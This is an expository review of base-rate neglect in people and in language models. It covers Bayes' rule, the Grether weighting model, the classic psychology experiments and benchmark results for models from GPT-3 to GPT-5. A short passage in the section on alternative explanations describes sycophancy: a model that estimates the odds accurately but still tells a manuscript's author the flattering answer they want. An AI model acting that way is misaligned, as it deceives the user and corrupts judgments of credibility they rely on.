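# Do language models neglect base rates when judging the credibility of claims?

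## Base rates, reference classes and what counts as neglect

A base rate is the share of cases in a group for which something is true. If 40 of every 100 findings in a field hold up when other researchers repeat the work, the base rate for findings in that field is 40%. A sensible judge of credibility starts from that figure and adjusts it as far as the evidence in the particular case warrants. Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than it has under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Psychologists have studied this error in people since the early 1970s.

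People now constantly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a study will replicate, whether a startup is worth backing, whether a news item is real, or whether their own new idea is a breakthrough. In some of these groups, true cases are a small minority, so a model that ignores the base rate will accept too many claims, while one that relies on it too heavily will reject the rare claim that is true. Testing for either error is hard because several different faults can produce the same credulous answer.

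### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the claim before considering a piece of evidence, and is normally taken from the base rate. The posterior is the probability of the claim after considering that evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

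In an invented case, a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, each claiming to settle an open problem, and one of them is correct. A reviewer passes 95% of correct manuscripts and 10% of incorrect ones. The reviewer can therefore expect to pass 0.95 correct manuscripts and 99.9 incorrect ones, or 100.85 in all. A passed manuscript thus has about a 0.9% chance of being correct (0.95/100.85). The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result faster. Prior odds of 1 to 999, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9.5 (95% over 10%), give posterior odds of 9.5 to 999.

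Most people find this hard to believe at first. The reviewer is fairly good, and the approval raised the manuscript's chance of being right more than ninefold, but that chance was almost zero to begin with. If three reviewers with the same record judged the paper independently and all passed it, its chance of being right would still be only 46%. Real reviewers are seldom independent, because whatever fooled one is likely to fool the next. The weak point is that the reviewer passes 10% of wrong manuscripts. A single reviewer who passed only one wrong manuscript in a thousand would raise the chance as much as those three together.

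### The prior weight

Real judges fall somewhere between following the rule and ignoring the base rate altogether, and it helps to have a number for where. The usual one goes back to the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, restated the psychologists' claim about neglect within a more general model, one that leaves free how much the evidence counts and how much the prior counts:

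log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

When a and b both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule in logarithms. In the standard reading, given in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), a below 1 means under-reaction to the evidence and a above 1 means over-reaction. The coefficient b is the prior weight, with values below 1 meaning base-rate neglect and values above 1 meaning too much reliance on the prior. Experimenters often use the logarithmic form because it is a straight line. They give a judge many problems with different priors and evidence, fit the line, and read off the two weights.

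When the base rate is extreme, small departures of the prior weight b from 1 change the answer a good deal. For the passed manuscript, a judge with a prior weight of 1 answers 0.9%. At 0.9 the answer is 1.9%, about double. At 0.5 it is 23%, and at 0, which is complete neglect, it is 90%. A judge who assumes that right and wrong manuscripts are equally common would also answer 90%, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether a judge ignored the base rate or assumed it was 50%.

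The first experiments on whether people follow Bayes' rule found the opposite of base-rate neglect. In the 1960s Ward Edwards ran experiments with two bags of coloured chips, one holding 700 red and 300 blue, the other 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew twelve chips, replacing each before the next draw; eight were red and four blue. Most subjects put the probability that this was the mostly red bag at about 70%, but the right answer is 97%. Edwards used the name conservatism for this pattern, in which people change their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. Because the prior odds here are even, their logarithm is zero and the prior weight drops out of the formula. The shortfall therefore comes entirely from a, the weight on the evidence. An answer of 70% corresponds to a = 0.25, as if the subjects had counted a quarter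 of the evidence.

The diagnosis is harder when priors are uneven. Suppose one in ten claims of some kind is true, and a piece of evidence is nine times likelier if the claim is true. The posterior should be 50%, but a cautious judge says 25%. That judge may have weighted the prior correctly and the evidence too little (a = 0.5, b = 1), or the evidence correctly and the prior too much (a = 1, b = 1.5). Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that conservatism in general does not, on its own, show which of these errors occurred. Changing the prior distinguishes them. If half of such claims are true and the evidence stays the same, a judge who underweights evidence will say 75%, while a judge who only overweights the prior will say 90%, which is correct.

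The ambiguity also arises when a judge's answer is too high, which is the case that matters for credulity. A judge who says 75% where 50% is right may have a prior weight of 0.5, or may have a correct prior weight and an evidence weight of 1.5. People can make both errors at once. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports a fit of the Grether model to experimental subjects with a prior weight of 0.681 and an evidence weight of 2.196. Those weights come from a quite different task, so applying them to the passed manuscript is only an illustration. The prior weight alone would raise the answer from 0.9% to 8%, the evidence weight alone would raise it to 12%, and the two together would raise it to 56%.

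### What people do with base rates

In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave subjects short personality sketches and told them that the sketches were drawn at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers. One group read that the 100 people were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read that they were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then judged the same five sketches. One described Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who spends his free time on home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and subjects estimated the probability that he was an engineer.

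Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a fondness for carpentry, but the design doesn't require it. The ratio is the same for both groups, so dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels it and leaves the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 over 30/70, or 5.44. A judge who follows Bayes' rule must therefore give odds 5.44 times higher in the engineer-heavy condition, for every sketch. The subjects averaged 50% when engineers were the minority and 55% when they were the majority. These are odds of 1 and 1.22, which put the prior weight at very roughly 0.12.

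The subjects understood the base rates. When asked how likely it was that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read a description of a man named Dick, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, the median answer in both groups was 50%. They ignored the base rate even though the description gave them no useful information. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how closely a case resembles the typical member of a group, which doesn't depend on the group's size.

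In another of their studies, subjects were not given base rates. Graduate students in psychology read about Tom W., a tidy, dull and unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% of them put computer science above humanities and education. A separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students, and the psychology students must have known roughly as much. They relied on the sketch even though it came from personality tests, which they expected to predict the right field only 23% of the time. In a follow-up, subjects who ranked the fields for a student with no description produced an order fairly close to the base rates that a separate group had estimated, so they were able to use what they knew about base rates.

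Representativeness explains the answers about Jack and Tom W. better than it explains answers to the cab problem, which involves no stereotype. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab flees an accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12 to 17, or a 41% probability that the cab was Green. When Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to applicants to the Hebrew University and other volunteers, 36% answered 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy. Only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. Changing the order of the information, the colours or the percentages made little difference.

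Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people leave the base rate out because they think it has no bearing on the case. An earlier experiment by Lyon and Slovic supports this. They asked subjects to choose among written arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both mattered. The last is correct, but half the subjects chose the witness alone. Bar-Hillel also described when the error goes away, in the 1977 report and in the published version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980). People favor information about the specific case over a base rate that looks like a coincidence, but they combine the two when both seem equally relevant, for instance when the base rate appears to have a causal link to the outcome. They would presumably give more weight to a statistic about cab accidents than to a count of cabs.

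*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996), a critical review, argues that base rate neglect is less general than the textbooks of the time implied. On Koehler's reading of the experiments, including the lawyer–engineer study, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and the degree depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. The 5-point gap between Kahneman and Tversky's two groups was small but statistically significant, so the subjects neglected the base rate in the sense of giving it little weight, not in the sense of ignoring it. Grether's experiments also support this view, since they confirmed the psychologists' prediction for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but less clearly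 for the rest. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, accepted much of the critique but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) describes an experiment that used abstract problems instead of stories about cabs. Only 12.44% of the predictions matched Bayes' rule. Another 25.11% fell between the Bayesian answer and complete neglect, which is consistent with partial neglect, but 57.08% fell outside that range. A single prior weight can summarise such subjects on average, but it describes their individual answers poorly. The same caution applies to any machine whose answers vary widely.

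For anyone who has to present base-rate problems, the most useful result is that people reason better with counts than with percentages. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a medical problem in which 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but in an earlier study that the paper cites, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recast the numbers as counts that a doctor might have met in practice, which researchers call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those show the symptom; of the 990 others, 95 show it too. The answer, 8 out of 103, can almost be read off these counts. Given problems in this form, people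 with no training in statistics reached up to half of their answers by Bayesian reasoning.

Natural frequencies make the problem easier partly because the counts already include the base rate. The 95 false alarms outnumber the 8 true ones only because there are so many healthy people. Someone who works from the counts can therefore ignore the base rate and still get the right answer. So the format changes what a test measures, and a judge who does well with natural frequencies may still get the same problem wrong in percentages.

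### Which group does a claim belong to?

All these problems have a right answer because the experimenter supplied the group. A real manuscript that claims to settle an open problem in number theory belongs to the group of all manuscripts that make such claims. It may also belong to the group written by specialists in the field, the group in which colleagues have looked for an error for a month and found none, or the group whose proofs a computer has checked. The share of manuscripts that are right differs enormously among these groups. Given the verdict of the reviewer from before, the probability that the manuscript is right is 0.9% with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 9% with 1 in 100, and 33% with 1 in 20.

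A reference class is the group of comparable cases from which one takes a base rate, and the difficulty of choosing it is called the reference class problem. A narrower group can match the case more closely, but it contains fewer past cases, so its rate is less reliable. A rate from six cases tells us little, and a group so narrow that it contains only the manuscript being judged provides no rate at all. No formula settles this trade-off for every case. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a commentary on Koehler's review, argues that a base rate may permit a person to adopt it as their probability without requiring them to. He adds that in some cases the right answer may be a range rather than a definite probability.

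Choosing a reference class and weighing evidence also overlap more than the formula implies. The 0.9% for a passed manuscript is both a posterior and the base rate of the class "manuscripts that this reviewer has passed". Either description is fine as long as the reviewer's approval is counted only once. Someone who starts from the class of passed manuscripts and then treats the approval as new evidence will arrive at 8%, which is nine times too high, even though each step looks reasonable.

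Koehler also argued that real-world base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. A figure collected over twenty years may no longer hold if the field has changed in the last two. Someone who discounts an outdated base rate looks the same under the Grether formula as someone who neglects it.

Outside the laboratory, therefore, a single answer is rarely enough to show base-rate neglect. Better evidence comes from changing the stated base rate, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how far the answer moves, as Kahneman and Tversky did in their engineer-lawyer problem. Where no one can change the base rate, a researcher can collect many judgments and compare them with what turned out to be true. If a judge gives a 60% probability to each of a thousand claims and only 100 turn out to be true, the judge is too credulous about that sort of claim, whichever reference class one prefers.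 This comparison measures the size of the error but doesn't establish its cause.

### Three failures and two other explanations

Three judges can all think the passed manuscript is probably right, each because of a different error. The first has read that only 1 in 1,000 is right and still says 90%. This judge underweights a base rate that is given, which is the failure the cab problem brings out. The second has read nothing about how many manuscripts are right, does not stop to wonder, and also says 90%. This judge fails to recall a base rate that is missing. This error is easy to overlook, since there is no number on the page to ignore. Bar-Hillel mentions an experiment by Hammerton (1973) that left the base rate out of such a problem entirely, and the subjects showed no sign of noticing that they lacked something they needed. The last judge remembers that a third of ordinary submissions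 to the journal are sound, correctly combines that figure with the reviewer's approval, and says 83%. This judge gives the prior its full weight of 1 but chooses the wrong reference class.

The remedies differ considerably. A reminder of the base rate helps only a judge who hadn't thought of it. More practice with Bayes' rule won't help someone whose only mistake was to treat a claim about a famous open problem as an ordinary submission. The second failure can come from not knowing a base rate or from knowing it and not using it. The judges in the Tom W. study knew the base rates but didn't use them. With a language model, one can often check which happened by asking for the base rate in a separate conversation, then seeing whether the model's judgment of the case reflects the figure it gave.

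Credulous answers can also come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If the manuscript's author asks whether it is right, a model may estimate the odds accurately and still give the answer the author wants. Presenting the same manuscript as the work of a stranger or a rival should reduce credulous answers caused by sycophancy, but not those caused by base rate neglect.

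The other possibility is that the judge overestimates the strength of the evidence. For example, a judge may assume that the reviewer passes 1% of wrong manuscripts when the true figure is 10%. The likelihood ratio then becomes 95 and the answer nearly 9%, even though the judge has given the base rate its full weight. A judge can also overrate a feature that is simply common. Shavit argues that judging from experience requires correcting for how often the sign occurs as well as how often the outcome does, and that without the first correction a frequent sign looks more telling than it is. Fluent prose and tidy notation are signs of this kind, at least if wrong manuscripts have them about as often as right ones. Shavit has yet to test the proposal that people make the two corrections separately, but the practical concern does not depend on it.

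To tell neglect from a misreading of the evidence, a tester has to vary the evidence as well as the base rate, or state how strong the evidence is. Problems like the one about the cabs state the strength. They also give the base rate, make the reference class clear and avoid subjects people have strong feelings about, so a wrong answer comes close to isolating neglect. They are the natural place to start with language models, and researchers have tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-5 on such textbook problems.

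## Textbook problems, from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Language models became much better at classic probability problems between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-5 (2025). *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) summarises earlier research in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often broke elementary rules of probability and sometimes did worse than people, while GPT-4 made fewer of these errors and beat people on some tests.

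Much of this evidence, however, has little to do with base rates. One of the most popular items is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists commonly attribute both this error, called the conjunction fallacy, and base-rate neglect to representativeness, so surveys of bias in language models tend to list the two together. But the answer to the Linda problem is the same whether bank tellers make up 1% of the population or 50%, so a correct answer doesn't show how a model weighs base rates.

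### The mammography problem in 2023

Talboy and Fuller (2023) tested a base-rate problem in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. They told each model to imagine that it was a human without reference materials and to answer without disclaimers. Then they described a mammography test and asked how likely a 40-year-old woman with a positive result was to have breast cancer. In March 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 applied Bayes' rule and got the right answer, while Google's Bard answered 10%, which Talboy and Fuller identify as the share of women who have the disease. In August, Bard applied Bayes' rule correctly and ChatGPT-3.5 got the problem wrong. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, got it right.

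The paper reports one answer per model in each session. A chatbot can answer the same question differently from one try to the next, so the reversal may be due to chance rather than a change in the models.

Bard's error in March also doesn't fit the paper's heading, base-rate neglect. Neglecting the base rate means judging by the test result alone. If Bard repeated the share of women with the disease, it made the opposite mistake of ignoring the test result, which in Grether's formula means a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of 0.

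In a follow-up, Talboy and Fuller removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a number. Both GPT models answered 10%, and Bard answered 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects. The paper gives the right answer as 7.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a base rate of 10%. A positive result would lower the probability of cancer only if it were more likely in women without cancer than in women with it. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's version of the problem, 1% of women have cancer and the answer is 7.8%, so the 10% base rate may be a slip for 1%, or for 10 in 1,000. In that case, the GPT models did not repeat the base rate, and their answer was only about two points too high.

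Whatever the intended figures were, the version without numbers tests a different ability. A model can't calculate 7.7% from a problem that contains no percentages, so it has to recall suitable figures from its training. If it fails to recall the missing base rate correctly, its answer will be wrong even if it weights the figures perfectly.

Another of the paper's questions, which also omits base rates, describes Steve as shy and withdrawn but helpful and asks how likely he is to work in each of five occupations. All three models chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller mark this as biased because, they say, without further information Steve is equally likely to have any of the five jobs. That doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, since occupations differ in size and the description is evidence, though perhaps weak evidence. If one of the other occupations has twenty times as many workers as librarianship,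 librarian is the better guess only if Steve's description is more than twenty times as common among librarians as among those workers. Giving each job 20% would also ignore the sizes of the occupations, as the models may well have done.

Other results from this period are harder to use because later papers describe them differently. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) concluded that earlier language models made errors resembling those of human intuition, and that these errors vanished with ChatGPT. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks as semantic illusions and cognitive-reflection problems, meaning short questions with a tempting wrong answer. Neither measures the use of base rates. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Hagendorff and others for nearly the opposite claim, that models show anchoring,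 framing and other biases about as often as people do.

Huang and colleagues also write that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans. If correct, this would be the most relevant result of the period. But Huang and colleagues' reference list gives Talboy and Fuller's article the title of an unrelated one about BIG-Bench, a set of tests, and their account of Hagendorff's work is doubtful. The claim about GPT-4 is therefore worth checking against the original article before relying on it.

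### Jack the engineer and twelve models

Bini, Cong and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). They put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 100 answers from each model to each question. Ten questions concern beliefs and six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.5. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake people most often make) or other.

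Their base-rate question is Kahneman and Tversky's description of Jack, the careful man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. The prompt presents him twice, first as drawn from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers and then from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Each time the model must give the probability that he is an engineer, a confidence level and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. It must also say whether its reasoning was mainly intuitive or mainly analytical. The Linda problem is a separate question in the set. The four most advanced large models did as follows:

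| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Rational answers on Jack | Rational answers on Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 overall, but it gave no rational answers to the question about Jack in 100 tries. Ten of its answers followed the human pattern and 90 fitted neither category. Llama 3 70B was the weakest of the four models on beliefs in general, but it answered the question about Jack correctly every time. A model's overall score on belief questions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles base rates.

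The study's main finding is that answers to belief questions grow more rational as models become newer and larger. The four models in the table gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and 24 points more often than smaller models of the same generation. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On preference questions, the more advanced models instead gave more human-like answers. The trend on belief questions is large, but only one of the ten questions is about base rates. The newest of the twelve models also dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced that generation.

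If answers counted as rational when they passed the test in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the perfect scores on Jack rule out base-rate neglect but don't show whether the models used his description. Under that test, a judge who follows Bayes' rule must give odds that Jack is an engineer 5.44 times higher when engineers are the majority than when they are the minority. Answers of 90% and 62% pass, but so do 70% and 30%, which a model would give if it copied the two base rates and ignored the description.

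The prompt also makes the base rate hard to miss. Each human subject saw only one mix of professions, but the prompt gives the models both mixes with the same description, and each question repeats the number of engineers. Although the prompt includes an instruction to treat the two scenarios as separate, it is still obvious that only the numbers have changed. Putting the two versions in separate conversations would make the comparison with the human experiment fairer.

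Bini and colleagues also told the models to think like a rational investor. Across all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to belief questions by only 3.3 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from chance.

### When a benchmark counts evidence as bias

Pooling is a bigger problem in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, which covers dozens of biases. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For judgment and decision-making, they took 100 pairs of prompts for each of 30 biases from an existing dataset. Both prompts in a pair describe the same situation, but one adds information meant to trigger a bias. The model answers each prompt with a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. The added information lowered the answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

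This part of the benchmark covers 30 biases, including base-rate neglect, but these averages combine all of them. The paper also shows how an instruction to avoid bias affected ten individual biases, but base-rate neglect isn't among them.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark treats the model's answer without the added information as correct. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager who must judge whether another company's planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The second version adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and gained market share. The benchmark counts any sizeable change in the answer as bias. But the competitor's success is one case from the reference class of similar launches, so a sensible judge would raise the estimate a little. A model that never changed its answers in response to such evidence would get a perfect score.

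The same confusion affects the paper's experiments on the models' internal activations. Huang and colleagues compared these activations under two instructions. The instruction they label as encouraging bias tells the model that earlier examples of similar situations often predict future performance. The one they label as correcting bias tells it that such examples don't reliably predict future performance. These labels are backwards for base rates, because a base rate is a summary of earlier examples of similar cases.

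The researchers cut their bias scores by 26% to 32% by shifting the activations along directions found with such pairs of instructions. On judgment tasks, though, a lower score could partly mean that the model gives less weight to a track record, and someone using a model to assess business plans would want it to give more.

### GPT-5 and the rules of probability

In their study of GPT-5, Imannezhad and colleagues avoid pooling and state clearly what they measure. They compare the model with 553 people whose judgments Pothos and three other researchers had collected shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each person gave a number from 0 to 100 in answer to each of 78 questions, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, or to win both Ohio and Missouri.

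The researchers ran a matching GPT-5 session for each person, first telling the model to be, for example, a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. They then gave it the original instructions, which asked for first impressions and for answers that treated the election result as unknown. To imitate human memory, they let the model see only its seven most recent questions and answers. The sessions took place in November 2025 and produced 43,134 estimates.

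GPT-5 was far more consistent than the people. It broke the conjunction rule, rating two events together as likelier than one of them alone, in 18.8% of its judgments about both events happening, compared with 58.5% for the people. It rated the chance of at least one of two events happening as lower than the chance of one of them alone in 18.7% of such judgments, compared with 57.5% for the people. In 37% of the people's conjunction errors, they made the more severe mistake of rating the two events together as likelier than each event alone, compared with only 0.5% of GPT-5's conjunction errors.

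The two candidates' chances of winning a state should add up to 100%. People's totals were off by 25 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's by almost nothing. The design made this easy for GPT-5 because the six questions about a single candidate in a single state came first. With a memory of seven answers, GPT-5 could see all its earlier ones and find the second candidate's chance by subtraction. However, people also answered the same six questions in one block, and their totals were still off.

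Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, because knowing who won in 2020 might have helped GPT-5. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for the either-or questions.

All these tests check for coherence, meaning whether a judge's probabilities fit together, not whether any of them is accurate. The manuscript that passed in the earlier example had a 0.9% chance of being correct. A judge who says it is 90% likely to be right and 10% likely to be wrong is coherent, but the 90% estimate is a hundred times too high. Some of the 78 questions are conditional, such as how likely Biden is to win Michigan if Donald Trump wins Missouri, and these could show whether GPT-5's answers follow Bayes' rule. But the researchers don't use them that way and leave belief revision to future work.

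All four advanced models in the study by Bini and colleagues solved the Linda problem in each of 100 tries. GPT-5 is newer than those models, but it broke the rule that problem tests in nearly a fifth of its judgments about elections. The Linda problem sets two statements side by side and asks which is more probable, which makes the rule easy to recognize for anyone who knows it. The election questions come one at a time and look like requests for a forecast.

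### Have the models memorised the answers?

The classic problems and their solutions have been in print for decades, so a language model's training data probably include many copies of both. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models do better on questions about beliefs partly because more training data and computing power help them identify statistical truths. But more data would also include more copies of the textbook answers, which larger models might simply recall. Both explanations predict the same score on a familiar problem.

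The most striking evidence for the suspicion comes from Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built for fast decisions. Jev chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing out its reasoning. Imperatrice and colleagues tested it in the autumn of 2026 on the classic conjunction problem and on an edited version. In both, one option says that a person has a certain occupation, and the other adds that the person belongs to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version wrongly all 500 times. The order of the options did not affect its choices. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 95%.

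These 500 answers all came from one prompt, so they show only that Jev responds consistently to that prompt, which might be unusual. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, the wording, the language and the plausibility of the added detail, and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It got eleven scenarios right on every try and nine wrong on every try. The order of the options now mattered a great deal, and in two scenarios changing it moved the accuracy from 0% to 100%.

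If Jev had simply memorised the answer about Linda, it should have failed nearly all the new scenarios, but it didn't. It also solved three adapted cognitive-reflection problems on every try. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, but so might the wording of particular scenarios, and Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish that Jev memorised the original problem. Under either explanation, a perfect score on the original would have badly overstated how well Jev applies the rule elsewhere.

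The study contains no base-rate problem, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to base rates. Jev also answers at once and can't write out a calculation, so we can infer little from its failures about models that calculate first. Chatbots solved the mammography problem in 2023 by applying Bayes' rule explicitly, and a model that works through the formula depends less on having seen the answer.

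Base-rate problems also make memorisation easier to detect, because a tester can change the numbers so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the Linda problem the correct choice is always the single statement, so a model that has learned to pick the shorter option will get every version right. The published answer to the cab problem is 41%, but if only 2% of cabs are Green and the witness is right 90% of the time, the correct answer is 16%. A model that recalls the published solution will still answer 41%, and one that neglects the base rate will answer 90%. A tester could also replace the cabs with parcels or birds, to see whether the model can still identify the structure. None of the studies above reports a test of this kind.

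The best evidence that the improvement goes beyond memorised answers comes from a less famous task in the study by Bini and colleagues. They generated hundreds of random series of numbers, which the models could not have memorised, then showed the models a graph of the first 40 values in each and asked for forecasts. In most of the series, a high or low value tends to drift back towards the long-run average, and the forecaster has to judge how quickly. A forecaster who expects too little drift gives the latest value too much weight and the average too little, an error closely related to base-rate neglect.

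When forecasting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the right weights, whereas their smaller versions relied too heavily on the latest value, as people do. The large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, and also one step ahead when the prompt described the type of random process more exactly, although that information should have helped. So the skill extends only partly to new material.

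### What a correct answer establishes

A correct answer to the mammography or cab problem shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule when the problem supplies all the numbers and is recognisable as a probability exercise. Several models from 2023 and 2024 couldn't do this, or did it only some of the time. Whether a model applies the rule may depend on cues in the prompt. Talboy and Fuller noticed that their models tended to use a formula when the prompt contained figures, and gave familiar wrong answers when it didn't.

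Questions about credibility rarely contain such cues. Someone who asks a model whether a new finding is likely to hold up will usually paste in an abstract and say nothing about how many findings in the field replicate. To answer well, the model has to notice that the base rate matters, recall or estimate it, decide which group of findings to take it from, and judge how much the details in the abstract should change it. In a textbook problem, all of this is already done and the model only has to multiply. A model that solves the problem may still fail at any of the earlier steps, though there is little reason to trust a model on credibility questions if it fails even when given the numbers.

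## The Jason and Adam experiments: a vivid description against a base rate

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) ran three tests in July and August 2024 to find out when models stop following Bayes' rule, giving the models less of the needed information each time. The first test, like a textbook problem, supplied every number the calculation needs. The second stated the base rate but used a personality sketch as the evidence, and the exact strength of such evidence is unknown. The third left out the base rate as well, so the models had to recall it.

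In the first test, fifteen models answered sixteen questions. One question is a reworded version of the cab problem. In a city where 15% of people are tall, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that an attacker was tall. The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got this right 96% of the time, and the six smallest or oldest got it right 11% of the time. But the question uses the same numbers as the original problem, so a model could also have passed by remembering the published answer, a 41% chance that the attacker was tall. In a variant, 15% is the share of attackers who are tall, not the share of the city's population. People tend to do better when the base rate is causally linked to the outcome in this way, but the strongest models did worse, answering correctly 75% of the time.

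Li and Rui also appear to have marked one question wrongly. The question adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was short. They accepted answers between 40% and 43%, but the second witness lowers the probability to about 23% if the witnesses err independently. The strongest models scored only 39% on this question, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

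### The Jason test

For the second test, Li and Rui adapted Kahneman and Tversky's problem about engineers and lawyers. They told each model that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors and written a description of each. In one version, 75 were computer scientists and 25 worked in the humanities. The other version reversed these numbers. The model then read a description of a man named Jason, drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist.

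As in the original problem, the strength of the description cancels out when one compares the two versions, so only the prior odds matter. They are 75 to 25, or 3, in the first version and 1/3 in the second. A judge who follows Bayes' rule must therefore give odds nine times higher in the first version.

One of the three descriptions was meant to be uninformative. It says that Jason is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. In another, he resembles a stereotypical computer scientist, a careful and conservative man who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles and dislikes drawing and writing. In the third, he is imaginative, emotional, fond of reading and travel, and not very technical. Li and Rui gave each model each description 300 times, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers.

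The prior weight is the logarithm of the observed odds ratio divided by the logarithm of the correct one. For GPT-4o and the stereotypical computer scientist, the observed ratio is 1.25, so the weight is log 1.25 / log 9, or 0.10. The same calculation gives the other weights in this table:

| Judge | Answers for the stereotypical computer scientist (high and low base rate) | Odds ratio | Prior weight | Prior weight, humanities description | Prior weight, useless description |
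|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78%, 74% | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 82%, 79% | 1.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76%, 65% | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89%, 76% | 2.58 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large | 84%, 77% | 1.62 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88%, 83% | 1.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| People (engineers and lawyers) | 81%, 67% | 2.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

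When the description was useless, four of the six models gave the base rate almost exactly, so they could identify it and apply it. When the description made Jason resemble a computer scientist or a humanities scholar, the base rate hardly affected their answers. Representativeness predicts this pattern, which would be hard to explain as poor arithmetic.

At least one of GPT-4o's two answers must be wrong, though the design doesn't show which. The answer of 78% with 75 computer scientists would be correct if the description were 1.2 times as common among computer scientists as among humanities scholars, but the answer of 74% with 25 computer scientists would be correct only if the description were 8.5 times as common.

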